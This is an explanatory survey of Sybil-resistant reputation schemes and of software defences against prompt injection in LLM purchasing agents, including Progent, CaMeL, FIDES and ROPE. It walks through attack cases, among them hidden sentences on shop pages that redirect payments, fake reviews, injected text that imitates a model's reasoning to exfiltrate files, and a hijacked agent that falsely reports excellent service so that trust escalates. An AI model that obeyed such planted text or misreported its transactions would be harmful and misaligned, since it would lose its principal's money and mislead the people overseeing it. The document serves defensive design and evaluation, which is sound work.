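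When names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting for one period against anyone who has just cheated. When names are free, a cheater can avoid this punishment by taking a new one, so new names have to carry a penalty. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, called "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate but veterans defect against them with probability $q$.

Consider a veteran who is tempted to cheat. Cheating earns 1 extra now. With probability $1-\alpha$ the player is still in the game next period, this time as a newcomer. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability $1-\alpha$, and then gets −1 instead of 1 with probability $q$. The player also gives up a veteran's chance to exploit a newcomer, which is worth $\alpha q$. If the population is large and mistakes are rare, cheating doesn't pay as long as

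$$(1-\alpha)\,q\,\bigl[2(1-\alpha)+\alpha\bigr]\ge 1,\quad\text{that is,}\quad q\ge\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}.$$

If a tenth of the players leave each period ($\alpha = 0.1$), veterans have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. Each such meeting produces a total payoff of 1 instead of 2, so the average payoff per player falls from 1 to $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, or about 0.95. Almost all of the exploited newcomers are honest.

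Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes and fewer than 30% leave each period, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one that transfers payoff from newcomers to veterans. Veterans must earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to start again under a new identity, and this transfer is the least wasteful way to create that gap. If players never made mistakes, everyone could instead cooperate until the first defection and then never again. But under that arrangement, a single mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation.

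An entry fee could replace the dues, but the same sum matters more to some people than to others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten periods on average and rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. To stop a rich player from cheating and buying a new name, the fee $F$ has to satisfy $0.9\times 0.01F\ge 1$, so it must be at least about 111. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 from joining, so any fee high enough to deter the rich would shut out the poor.

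### Names that are free but irreplaceable

As a remedy, Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one free name for each "arena", such as an auction site or a group of support forums, and never a second. An intermediary uses a technique called a blind signature to issue the names without learning who has which.

1. A person creates a new pair of keys and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
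2. The person sends the disguised key to the intermediary, in a request signed with their real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has no name in this arena yet, then signs the disguised key.
4. The person removes the disguise. What remains is a valid signature on a key that the intermediary has never seen.

Players can still use ordinary, disposable names, but others will refuse to cooperate with them. Honest players therefore choose permanent ones, newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment until they earn trust, and cooperation returns to the level it would reach under real names. Ford and Strauss similarly argue that accountability usually fails because identities are disposable rather than because they are anonymous.

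The intermediary is the kind of authority that Douceur's result shows is needed, though it learns little. It could still guess who owns a name by watching which new name appears just after a request, so people should wait a random time before using their new names.

### Why a better average won't help

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of reputation formulas can't take the place of an authority in a market.

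Let $G$ be a graph that records how much each party trusts each other party, and let a reputation function $F$ give party $v$ the score $F_v(G)$. The function is symmetric if swapping the parties' labels only swaps their scores, so that a score depends only on a party's position in the graph. PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, is symmetric.

In a Sybil attack on $F$, party $v$ adds identities, assigns any trust it likes between them, and divides the trust it receives from others among its identities. The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) distinguish two standards of resistance. $F$ is value-Sybil-proof if none of $v$'s identities can score higher than $v$ did alone. It is rank-Sybil-proof if none of them can score as high as a party that outscored $v$ before the attack.

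To see why no symmetric function is rank-Sybil-proof, suppose a seller $v$ scores lower than a rival $w$. The seller creates enough fake identities to build a complete copy of the graph, with a fake $w'$ in the rival's position. The enlarged graph has two identical halves. Swapping them changes nothing, so a symmetric function must give $w'$ the same score as $w$. The seller controls $w'$, so it now has an identity that ties with the rival. The only symmetric functions this attack doesn't defeat are those that never rank one party above another. The attack requires copying the whole market, but Loiseau also gives a stronger theorem, in which an attacker limited to one extra identity still defeats every symmetric function.

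Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric functions resist attacks that use multiple identities. These functions measure reputation from a chosen starting point, such as the manager's firm, so an agent's score can vary with that starting point.

### Limiting fakes to the trust they receive

One such function treats trust as water flowing through pipes. Each link from one party to another has a capacity, and a party's score is the maximum flow that can reach it from the starting point. Fake identities can receive flow only through links from honest parties. If $H$ is the set of honest parties, $A$ is the set of the attacker's identities and $c(u,v)$ is the capacity of the link from $u$ to $v$, then

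$$\text{total flow from } H \text{ to } A\ \le\ C(H,A)=\sum_{u\in H,\,v\in A}c(u,v).$$

Links between fakes do not appear in the sum, so the attacker gains nothing by adding more of them.

The firm can use the same limit to weight reviews. It has dealt with the three real reviewers, Ana, Ben and Carla, and extends 1 unit of trust to Ana, 1 to Ben and 2 to Carla. Carla once bought something from one of the seller's twenty accounts, was satisfied, and extends 1 unit to that account. The fake accounts trust each other without limit. Each review counts in proportion to the flow that reaches its author, up to 1 unit.

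Ana, Ben and Carla receive 1 unit each. The twenty fakes have to share the single unit that comes through Carla, so the weighted rating is

$$\frac{2+2+2+5}{4}=2.75.$$

| Fake five-star reviews | Plain average | Maximum-flow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 20 | 4.61 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 4.99 | 2.75 |

The rule doesn't detect fake accounts. If the firm also extended 2 units each to Ana and Ben, and they each passed 1 unit on to a fake account, the rating would rise to 3.5. But the attacker now has to win honest people's trust, which is slower than opening accounts. The rule also gives no weight to real customers whom nobody in the network trusts yet, so they are treated much like the newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's game.

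According to Loiseau, maximum flow is value-Sybil-proof but not rank-Sybil-proof. A seller can't raise its own score by creating extra identities, but it can withdraw its recommendation to overtake a rival whose trust flows through it. PathRank, which ranks parties by the shortest chain of trust from the starting point, is both value- and rank-Sybil-proof. Withdrawing a recommendation in PathRank hurts only parties further along the chain, which already rank below the seller.

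### Applying the limit to payments

Post, Shah and Mislove used maximum flow in Bazaar, a reputation system for online marketplaces. Bazaar builds its network from past successful transactions. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) adapts this approach for agents that choose and pay service providers without human review, in markets that anyone can join. Fake reviewers are already common in the public registries that such markets use. If an agent spends more on better-rated providers, fake reviews could cause it to lose any amount.

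AgentValve is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. It measures trust as an amount of money and handles a payment of $W$ in three steps.

1. The buyer's agent finds one or more chains of trust to the provider that together have $W$ of free capacity.
2. The program checks the chains, transfers the money and reserves the capacity, so that no other payment can rely on it.
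3. The buyer reports on the service. A good report frees the capacity and adds $W$ of direct trust from buyer to provider. A neutral one only frees the capacity. A bad one destroys it. If no report arrives by the deadline, the program treats the result as neutral.

If honest agents extend two links worth $10 each to an attacker's group of fake identities, they can have at most $20 at risk at any moment, even if the fakes extend $1,000 to each other. Zhang and colleagues proved this for any number of fakes and tested it with up to 10,000. The amount at risk stayed at the limit, while two simpler policies that added up positive feedback let it grow 10,000-fold. The test shows that the program does what the proof requires, but not how hard it is for an attacker to raise the limit, because the researchers held honest agents' trust in the attacker fixed.

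New providers need some trust to begin with. They can pay a non-refundable fee to receive an equal amount of capacity from a "TrustRoot", a party that the designers assume is honest. Splitting the fee among a thousand fake providers buys no more capacity than paying it all for one. The TrustRoots don't have to identify anyone, but someone has to choose them, so the system still needs some authority.

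An attacker can also pose as a buyer, pay through honest agents and file bad reports to destroy the trust between them. AgentValve limits each chain to $H_{\max}$ links, so the attacker can destroy at most $H_{\max}-1$ dollars of trust for each dollar that its agents have paid to honest agents.

The main practical drawback is that many honest payments fail. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 parties and 1,628 links from about six months of transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and tried 100 payments. The network had too little capacity for 44 of them whatever the route, and only 50 succeeded under the loosest route limits they reported. Almost all payments succeeded in denser artificial networks, so the system may work better once a market is established. Checking and recording a simple payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

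The limit only restricts how much an attacker can take at one time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the program frees the capacity and the attacker can take another $20.

### Proving that someone is a person

An authority that gives each person one identity must tie it to something people can't easily have two of. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) compares several attempts to do this. World, a private operator, scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. Idena had everyone take a test at the same time, which meets Douceur's requirement for simultaneous checks. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings that give each person one online persona. Other schemes rely on a phone number or a subscription, and an attacker pays no more for one than an ordinary user does.

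Adler and colleagues called the general idea personhood credentials. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder can prove that they have it without revealing who they are. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so one person could have up to ten identities on a site that accepts ten issuers.

Porcelli would use the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer their residents. An issuer checks the wallet once and hands out a limited number of blind-signed tokens. The person's browser spends one at each site, and the site learns only that a trusted issuer vouches for someone. A person could then appear as at most $k$ visitors on a site in a given period, ideally $k=1$. This limit can't be guaranteed yet, because it needs wallets that restrict each person to one pseudonym with the issuer.

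None of these schemes stops people from renting out their credentials. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their real identity, but some of Idena's users rented their keys to "puppeteers" who controlled many accounts. They may have been willing to do so because a key was worth little to them outside Idena. Lending out a national identity is a serious risk, so renting should be less common in a wallet-based scheme, though poor people would still have a reason to sell.

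### Which identities to count

A personhood credential covers a human, but the human may run many agents. Suppose the manager's firm has forty purchasing agents, running as several hundred processes. If a review site allows one review per key or per process, the firm can write as many reviews as it likes. A limit of one review per agent is hardly better, because the firm can make a new agent by changing a sentence in the standing instructions.

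For reviews and votes, the best unit to count is the principal, because the aim is to measure how many separate customers were satisfied, and forty agents spending one firm's money are one customer. Counting this way requires each agent to carry a credential that links it to its principal, as delegation tokens can. Porcelli's scheme works similarly for individuals, since a program that someone vouches for uses up that person's quota.

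Counting principals has loopholes too. A firm can register subsidiaries, and a firm with 500 employees could ask each employee for a personhood credential. The site could also require proof of purchase, so that every fake review costs at least the seller's fees and taxes on a sale. AgentValve avoids this problem by counting trust instead of principals. One client may register many agents, each with its own record, and the limit covers all of an attacker's agents together without anyone having to identify which agents are the attacker's. The drawback is that an honest firm's second agent starts with no record.

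Penalties should fall on the principal, but a record meant to predict how well an agent will do a job should belong to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools. Even votes from forty unrelated firms may be worth much less than forty independent votes if all the firms' agents run on one model, because the same misleading page could fool them all.

### The cost to privacy

A site needs more information to keep records about people than to count them. Under Porcelli's token scheme, nobody can tell whether two visits to a site came from the same person. The site can limit how often each person votes, but it can't build up a reputation for anyone, because that requires a name that the person keeps from one visit to the next.

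Friedman and Resnick's permanent names last only within an arena, and someone has to decide how large it should be. They ask whether it should cover one category of auctions on eBay, all of eBay or every auction site. A wider arena gives buyers more history to judge by and makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also lets observers connect more of what a person does. If the manager's firm used one name in every shop, a seller could look up the firm's past purchases and guess how much it would pay for a printer.

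A name that can't be replaced also makes errors harder to recover from, because someone whose key is stolen or whom a rival falsely accuses can't start again under a new one. The issuer has great power too, since a person it turns away may have no other way to get an identity. Any real scheme would need a way to appeal and to replace a lost key, and attackers would try to use both to get second identities.

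### A good record and the next page

Even a reputation system with no fake identities describes only past conduct. If an agent has completed $n$ independent dealings without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, or 0.3% after 1,000 dealings. But the rule holds only if the next dealing comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, which isn't the case when an attacker chooses what the agent reads next. If none of the first 1,000 pages contained a planted instruction, the record provides no evidence of how the agent will react to one. A good record may also attract attackers, since banks and sellers allow trusted agents to spend more.

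Friedman and Resnick's model includes players who defect by accident. The others have to punish them anyway, because otherwise cheats would claim that their defections were accidental too. Hijacked agents pose the same problem, because a bank can't easily distinguish a firm whose agent obeyed a hostile web page from a dishonest firm that falsely blames such a page. The bank may therefore have to penalise both.

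AgentValve's proof assumes that honest agents follow its rules, which a hijacked agent might not do. Suppose the manager's agent has $10 of direct trust in an attacker's account. Hidden text could make it pay the $10 and then report excellent service. Under AgentValve's rules, the report frees the reserved $10 and adds another $10 of trust, so the next payment can be $20, and the one after that $40. The payments would stop only when they reached the $300 limit in the agent's delegation token, which good reports don't raise.

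## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

A valid credential and a good record don't stop the manager's agent from obeying a hidden sentence. Some engineers therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey, and try to limit the harm it can do. They put ordinary software between the model and its tools to check each tool call against rules that a web page can't rewrite. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the reference monitor, which J. P. Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

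The rules follow two principles. Least privilege gives an agent only the permissions its current task needs. Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy, and blocks actions that the labels do not allow. In the printer purchase, least privilege limits how much the agent may pay and to whom, while information-flow control can also block the payment depending on where the payee's account number came from.

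### Permissions for a single task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply least privilege with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For the printer purchase, the list could be:

- allow the search tool and the browser;
- allow a payment if the amount is under $300 and the payee is on the firm's supplier list.

Progent refuses any call that matches no rule and returns an error message, so the agent can carry on with the task. If the hidden sentence leads the agent to pay an account that isn't on the list, the payment fails.

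Writing such a list by hand for every task would be tedious, so a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any text from strangers. The model can propose changes as the agent works. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the agent has to read the email to find out which tools it needs. But a planted instruction in another email could trick the model into adding a permission that the attacker wants.

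Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ permits. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P).$$

If $P'$ would permit any new call, the change needs approval, either from a person or under a setting the user chose in advance. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, however badly an attacker has misled the model. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement. In their tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

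This guarantee gives little protection if the first policy is loose. Suppose the firm has no supplier list and the manager names no shop, so the first policy permits a payment of under $300 to anyone, including the attacker. A hostile page could then cause the model to restrict payments to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept the change because it adds no permissions.

### Planning before reading

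A rule about payees can't distinguish an account number supplied by the manager from one on a stranger's page. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, tracks the source of every value.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program. It sees no untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
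3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a second, quarantined model reads the text. This model has no tools and can only return values in a fixed form, such as a name and a price.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy. Depending on the policy, it makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

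For the printer purchase, the program might look like this:

```
pages = search_shops("laser printer")
offer = ask_reader(pages, "best printer under $300",
                   fields = [model, price, account])
pay(offer.account, offer.price)
```

The hidden sentence can't add a deposit to this program, because the planning model finished writing the program before the agent opened the seller's page. The quarantined model reads the sentence and may obey it, but it can only put the attacker's account number in its answer. The tag shows that the number came from the page. If the policy accepts account numbers only from the user or the firm's records, the interpreter refuses the payment.

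According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the split between two models is Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern from 2023, meant to keep untrusted data out of the planner's context. CaMeL's protection assumes that the user's request is honest, that every tool call passes through the interpreter, and that the tags and policies are correct. The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's output, because it writes code to process that output without seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information, so it had to be added to every description.

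### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, in which the planning model chooses one step at a time. Every piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. The result is trusted only if all the inputs are trusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read it. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ may read one document and $B$, $C$ and $D$ may read another, only $B$ and $C$ may read a summary of both. Costa and colleagues write this operation as $\sqcup$ and use it in two policies.

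- **Integrity.** Let $\ell_f$ be the integrity label on the decision to call a tool, and $\ell_1,\ldots,\ell_n$ the labels on its arguments. A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if $\ell_f\sqcup\ell_1\sqcup\cdots\sqcup\ell_n=T$.
- **Confidentiality.** Let $S$ be the set of people who may read the data and $R$ the set of people who would receive it. A message goes out only if $R\subseteq S$.

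A model's output may depend on anything in its prompt, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of the whole prompt. If the planning model read one untrusted page, all its later decisions would be untrusted and it could no longer pay anyone. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it and store the answer in another untrusted variable.

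Sometimes the planning model needs to see the quarantined model's answer before it can choose the next step. FIDES can then restrict that answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options, and record the restriction in its label. A policy may accept such an answer even though it is untrusted, because a yes or no cannot contain a planted instruction.

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that for any given sequence of steps, secret data does not flow directly to places where an attacker can read it. But the attacker may still learn something from which steps the agent takes. For example, if the agent orders the expensive printer only when the firm's bank balance is high, a seller can guess at the balance from the order. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect flows, because that would essentially stop the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading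 a secret. They also assume that the labels are correct and that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

### The printer purchase, label by label

Suppose the firm's records list four approved shops and their bank accounts. The firm's policy allows a payment only if it is under $300 and the payee is either trusted or one of those four shops.

| Value | Integrity label | What the software does |
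|---|---|---|
| The manager's request and the $300 limit | Trusted | Shows them to the planning model |
| The four approved shops and their accounts | Trusted | Shows them to the planning model |
| Product pages and reviews, including the hidden sentence | Untrusted | Stores them in a variable |
| The account number in the hidden sentence | Untrusted | Refuses to pay it |
| The quarantined model's choice of shop | Untrusted, one of four options | Lets the planning model use it |
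| The price on the chosen shop's page | Untrusted, a number | Pays it if it is under $300 |

The false payment fails because the attacker's account number comes from an untrusted page and isn't one of the four options. Rewording the hidden sentence doesn't help the attacker, because the check doesn't use its text.

These designs don't block a biased recommendation. The quarantined model has to read the reviews to compare printers, so slanted reviews can influence its choice. Choosing one of four shops conveys only $\log_2 4=2$ bits of information, but that is enough to send the order to the wrong shop. If the seller with the fake reviews is on the approved list, the money goes to a genuine supplier's account, and that seller can charge $299 for a printer worth $150. The labels record that the choice depended on untrusted text, but they would record the same for a good choice.

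The designers know about this gap. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that make an agent favour one valid option over another, and Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly does not try to prevent misleading text. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the user's colleague without breaking any rule.

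### Accepting values from the right source

Many purchases involve a payee who isn't on a list of trusted payees. An honest shop's account number then comes from a web page, as an attacker's does, so a policy that rejects all untrusted payees blocks both. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to let more of these purchases through by using the user's request to determine which sources may supply each value.

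ROPE trusts three origins: the request itself, protected fields in the user's own records, and content from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated. If the manager writes "pay the invoice that Lee emailed me", ROPE can accept an account number from an email that really came from Lee's address, because an attacker can sign an email "Lee" but can't send it from that address.

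Before the agent starts, a language model called the router reads the request, some facts about the user's account and a table of sensitive arguments, such as the payee of a payment. It gives each argument a rule from a short fixed list. One rule accepts only values from the request, another also accepts values from named sources, and the loosest accepts any value. The router never reads untrusted content, so an instruction planted there can't influence it.

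Whenever the agent tries to change something outside itself, a verifier that uses no language model checks the call. If $x_p$ is the value of sensitive argument $p$ and $\pi(p)$ is the rule for that argument, the call goes ahead only if

$$x_p\in\mathrm{Adm}(\pi(p))\quad\text{for every sensitive }p.$$

For a rule about origins, $\mathrm{Adm}(\pi(p))$ contains the values that appear in full in text from an accepted source. The verifier compares whole values, so a trusted email that mentions notevil.com does not make evil.com acceptable.

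Ma and colleagues prove that a value that appears only in text an attacker could have written can never reach an argument with an origin rule. They also prove that, for any given value, rewording the planted text can't change the verifier's decision. Both proofs assume that the platform identifies sources truthfully, that the table lists every argument that could cause harm, and that the user's records contain only values of trusted origin.

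The condition on records is hard to maintain because the agent may write to them. An attacker could try to get the agent to add a new account to the supplier list and then pay that account. Ma and colleagues show that the records stay clean if each write must pass a check at least as strict as those on any later use of the value.

Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, ROPE does not track how the agent arrived at a value. It would reject a correct account number that the agent had pieced together from two trusted emails, because the full number appears in neither. It would also let a misled agent pay the wrong supplier if that supplier was on the correct list.

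### What the designers measured

The table gives the designers' own headline results. For CaMeL, it gives them as Narisetty and colleagues report them. AgentDyn is a benchmark of open-ended tasks that often require the agent to change its plan partway through.

| System | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Utility, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
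| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | None with CaMeL, within its threat model | 84%, 77% (under attack) |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 cases, 0 cases | 84%, 50% (average of four suites) |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 49.6%, 0.3% | 46.7%, 36.7% |

These figures come from fixed attacks on models from 2025 or earlier. *AutoDojo*, which shares authors with ROPE, found that such designs generally also hold up better than filters when the attacker adapts.

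FIDES's perfect score depends partly on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could appear. A company labelling its own data doesn't know which fields attackers will use. The result shows that the policy works when the labels are right, but not how often a company's labels would be right.

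Progent's 1.0% attack success rate shows that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies, even after reading hostile text. It is not really a test of monotonic confinement, because Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. Fewer attacks succeeded when the system rejected every expansion, and none did when a person reviewed the policies. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent with automatic approval cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to tell them apart.

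How much these designs reduce an agent's utility depends on the tasks. Progent had little effect on utility in AgentDojo, but when Ma and colleagues ran it on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed only 6.7% of tasks. With CaMeL it completed none. A rival team produced these numbers and may not have set up either system as its designers would, but the CaMeL result is consistent with its design, because a program written in advance is poorly suited to tasks that require new plans. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent.

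Better models can recover some of the lost utility. In FIDES, GPT-4o often confused variable names or read untrusted data it didn't need. When Costa and colleagues replaced it with the reasoning model o1, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68% under the same policies.

### When a model writes the policy

Three of the designs rely on a language model to turn a request into a program or a set of rules. This model can misread the request even if nobody attacks it. Ma and colleagues tested this by changing only ROPE's router. Across 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened 2 of the default rules and Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67. The attack success rate was 0.3% with Opus and 5.8% with Gemini.

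An operator can prevent this by ignoring any change that makes a rule looser than its default. With this restriction, no attack succeeded with any of the four routers Ma and colleagues tried, so a weak router need not make the agent less secure. But the agent completed only 15% to 18.3% of tasks with the three cheaper routers, at most half of what it completed with an unrestricted Opus router.

Progent's policy-writing model faces a harder problem because it reads untrusted tool results when it proposes updates. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile results may lead the model to relax the rules, and that the guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, which people also find hard to write. The solver partly addresses this by detecting every update that would expand the agent's permissions. But someone still has to judge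 whether each expansion is legitimate, and a manager who approves requests by reflex gives the attacker permissions the solver would have blocked.

Labels can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, so one forgotten label can let an attack through. All four designs also trust the user's request. If the manager copies a paragraph from a seller's website into the request, the agent treats any instruction planted in that paragraph as coming from the manager.

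### When the content decides what to do

*AutoDojo* sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. A fully specified request names the action and all its details. A parameter-open request, such as "pay the bill in this file", names the action but leaves a detail to outside content. An action-open request, such as "do everything on the to-do list at this address", leaves the action itself to outside content.

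Action-open requests are difficult to handle because the user wants the agent to follow instructions written elsewhere. Costa and colleagues found that in about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the correct sequence of steps depends on data the agent reads during the task. In many of these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES labels the file as untrusted, so its policy requires it to block the resulting payment.

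Some tasks are still possible if the quarantined model can only choose from a short list of options. If a user wants the agent to check for meeting requests and add them to a calendar, the quarantined model can output yes or no, and the planning model can then create the event. This works because the user has already described the possible action, so it doesn't work for a to-do list that could contain anything.

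ROPE runs into the same difficulty with parameter-open requests. In one test, a user asked the agent to visit an electricity company's website, download the bill and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which ROPE treats as text that anyone could have written, so it refused the payment. The number was correct and nobody had attacked the agent, but ROPE had little way to distinguish this bill from one in which an attacker had replaced the number. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE refused a call without any attack, 83 failed because the value the agent needed came only from text that an attacker could write.

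### Harm inside the permitted limits

In tests using fixed attacks from two benchmarks, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE across all the models tested. None of them contradicts the proofs. In 23 cases, the attacker's goal was to have the agent recommend a particular hotel, and the agent did so in its reply to the user. ROPE checks only tool calls, so it could not block these replies. The manager would be similarly unprotected if the agent recommended the overpriced printer and left a person to buy it.

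In another 21 cases, the harm was in the text of a message to a legitimate recipient. For instance, a user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice, but the article contained an instruction to send her a suspicious link as well. ROPE allowed the message because the user had named Alice. A rule about origins can't sensibly restrict the wording of a message that the agent is supposed to write. In the last 7 cases, the request let a sensitive value be determined entirely by text that an attacker could write, and the router allowed this.

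### Approvals and budgets that an attacker uses first

A firm may try to limit the damage from a hijacked agent by letting it send only one message, or by requiring approval for each message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof-checking program to test such limits on simplified agents. It compares each agent with a copy that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if planted instructions can't make it reveal anything about the user's data that the copy would never reveal.

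By this standard, it's unsafe to approve a tool without approving what the agent does with it. Suppose a user approves a reply to an email, and this gives the agent permission to send one message. A planted instruction can make it send private data first, which uses up the permission, so the real reply fails. A budget of one message has the same weakness if the agent reads the hostile text before sending it. Approving the exact reply prevents this, though an attacker who can measure when messages arrive may still learn something.

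Dongol also proves that a planted instruction cannot cause a leak if the software permanently withdraws every tool the instruction could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. This holds for any plan, provided that each instruction triggers a single call and that when the model obeys does not depend on secret data. If the software withdraws the tools only after the agent has read the secret, the attacker can act first. But an agent that has to reply to an email after reading it can't give up its ability to send messages.

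According to Dongol, CaMeL's designers argued for its security from its design but did not prove it. Dongol's own model of CaMeL's tags gives a mixed result. When the software refuses to send any private value to an outsider, nothing leaks whatever the quarantined model does, but the software also blocks the honest reply. A leak is possible if the program chooses between two branches based on the quarantined model's answer. The agent might send a harmless 1 in one branch and a harmless 0 in the other, and which one it sends can reveal a private fact. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, which Dongol has not yet analysed. Narisetty and colleagues add that CaMeL's designers themselves demonstrated two indirect leaks of this kind.

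These proofs are about leaks, and a payment to the wrong account may reveal nothing. But the lesson about approvals also applies to payments. If a manager approves "one payment of up to $300", that approval covers the attacker's payment as well as the shop's. Specifying the shop as payee and the exact amount limits the approval to the shop's payment.

### What identity can supply

These designs need reliable information about who is asking, who wrote a text and what the principal has allowed. Verified identity and delegation can provide some of this information.

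The delegation token still applies, so the agent can take only actions in $S_n\cap A(P)$, those that both the token and the task's policy allow. Because the bank itself checks the token, the token's limits hold even if the model that writes the policy makes a mistake or someone bypasses the policy software. The policy can exclude payees that the token allows.

Knowing who the principal is also helps the software choose the right standing rules. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each write rules, and applies them in order of priority. A user's request can't permit a payment that the organisation has explicitly forbidden. If the organisation's rules don't mention a call, Progent passes it to the next set of rules.

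Authenticated senders can supply labels. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can verify the address an email came from, and ROPE uses such checks to recognise the sources a user has named. But authentication doesn't establish authorisation. Ma and colleagues point out that a signed advertisement has perfect integrity even though the user never asked for it.

Which text the signature covers also matters. If a shop signs a whole product page, it signs the customer reviews on that page, including any hidden text in them. Software that treated the whole page as the shop's own words would trust an account number that a stranger had hidden in a review. A safer design would be for the shop to sign a short separate record with its name and bank account, and for the agent to take the payee only from that record.

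With such a record, the manager could write "buy a printer from this shop" and a system like ROPE could accept the shop's account without a supplier list. The record helps less if the manager asks for the best printer from any shop, because a dishonest seller can also sign its own account number.

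## Training and filtering against injected instructions: benchmark experiments

Some defences limit what a hijacked agent can do but leave the model just as likely to follow injected instructions. Others aim to prevent this, either by training the model to ignore those instructions or by using filters to catch them before the model reads them or before the agent acts on them. There is no proof that these defences work, so the evidence for them comes from experiments, mostly with fixed attacks.

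### Why models obey text from strangers

Models learn in training to follow instructions, and the role markers in a prompt do little to show them whose instructions count. Ye and colleagues found that the model they tested inferred the source of text from its writing style. They applied their role classifiers to a conversation that included a model's private reasoning. The classifiers gave the reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's words.

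Attackers can choose the style of the text they inject. In another test, Ye and colleagues hid a command on a web page that an agent had to summarise. With the command alone, all but one of the models sent out a private file in at most 2% of attempts. When they added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, every model sent it in 56% to 70% of attempts.

An attack's success also depends on small details of wording. In *AgentDojo*'s 2024 tests, a planted message that addressed GPT-4o and its user by their correct names succeeded in 47.7% of cases. Guessing either name wrong cut this to about 23%.

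Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist injected instructions. It may recognise that a command came from a web page, so the wording shouldn't matter, or it may have memorised what common attacks look like, so an unfamiliar one can still succeed. Both kinds of model get the same score on a benchmark of familiar attacks.

### How AgentDojo scores a defence

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same simulated environment. In the banking environment, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and an attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The original version had

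$$\underbrace{40\times 6}_{\text{workspace}}+\underbrace{21\times 5}_{\text{Slack}}+\underbrace{20\times 7}_{\text{travel}}+\underbrace{16\times 9}_{\text{banking}}=629$$

test cases. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, used a later version with 949, of which 560 are in the workspace environment.

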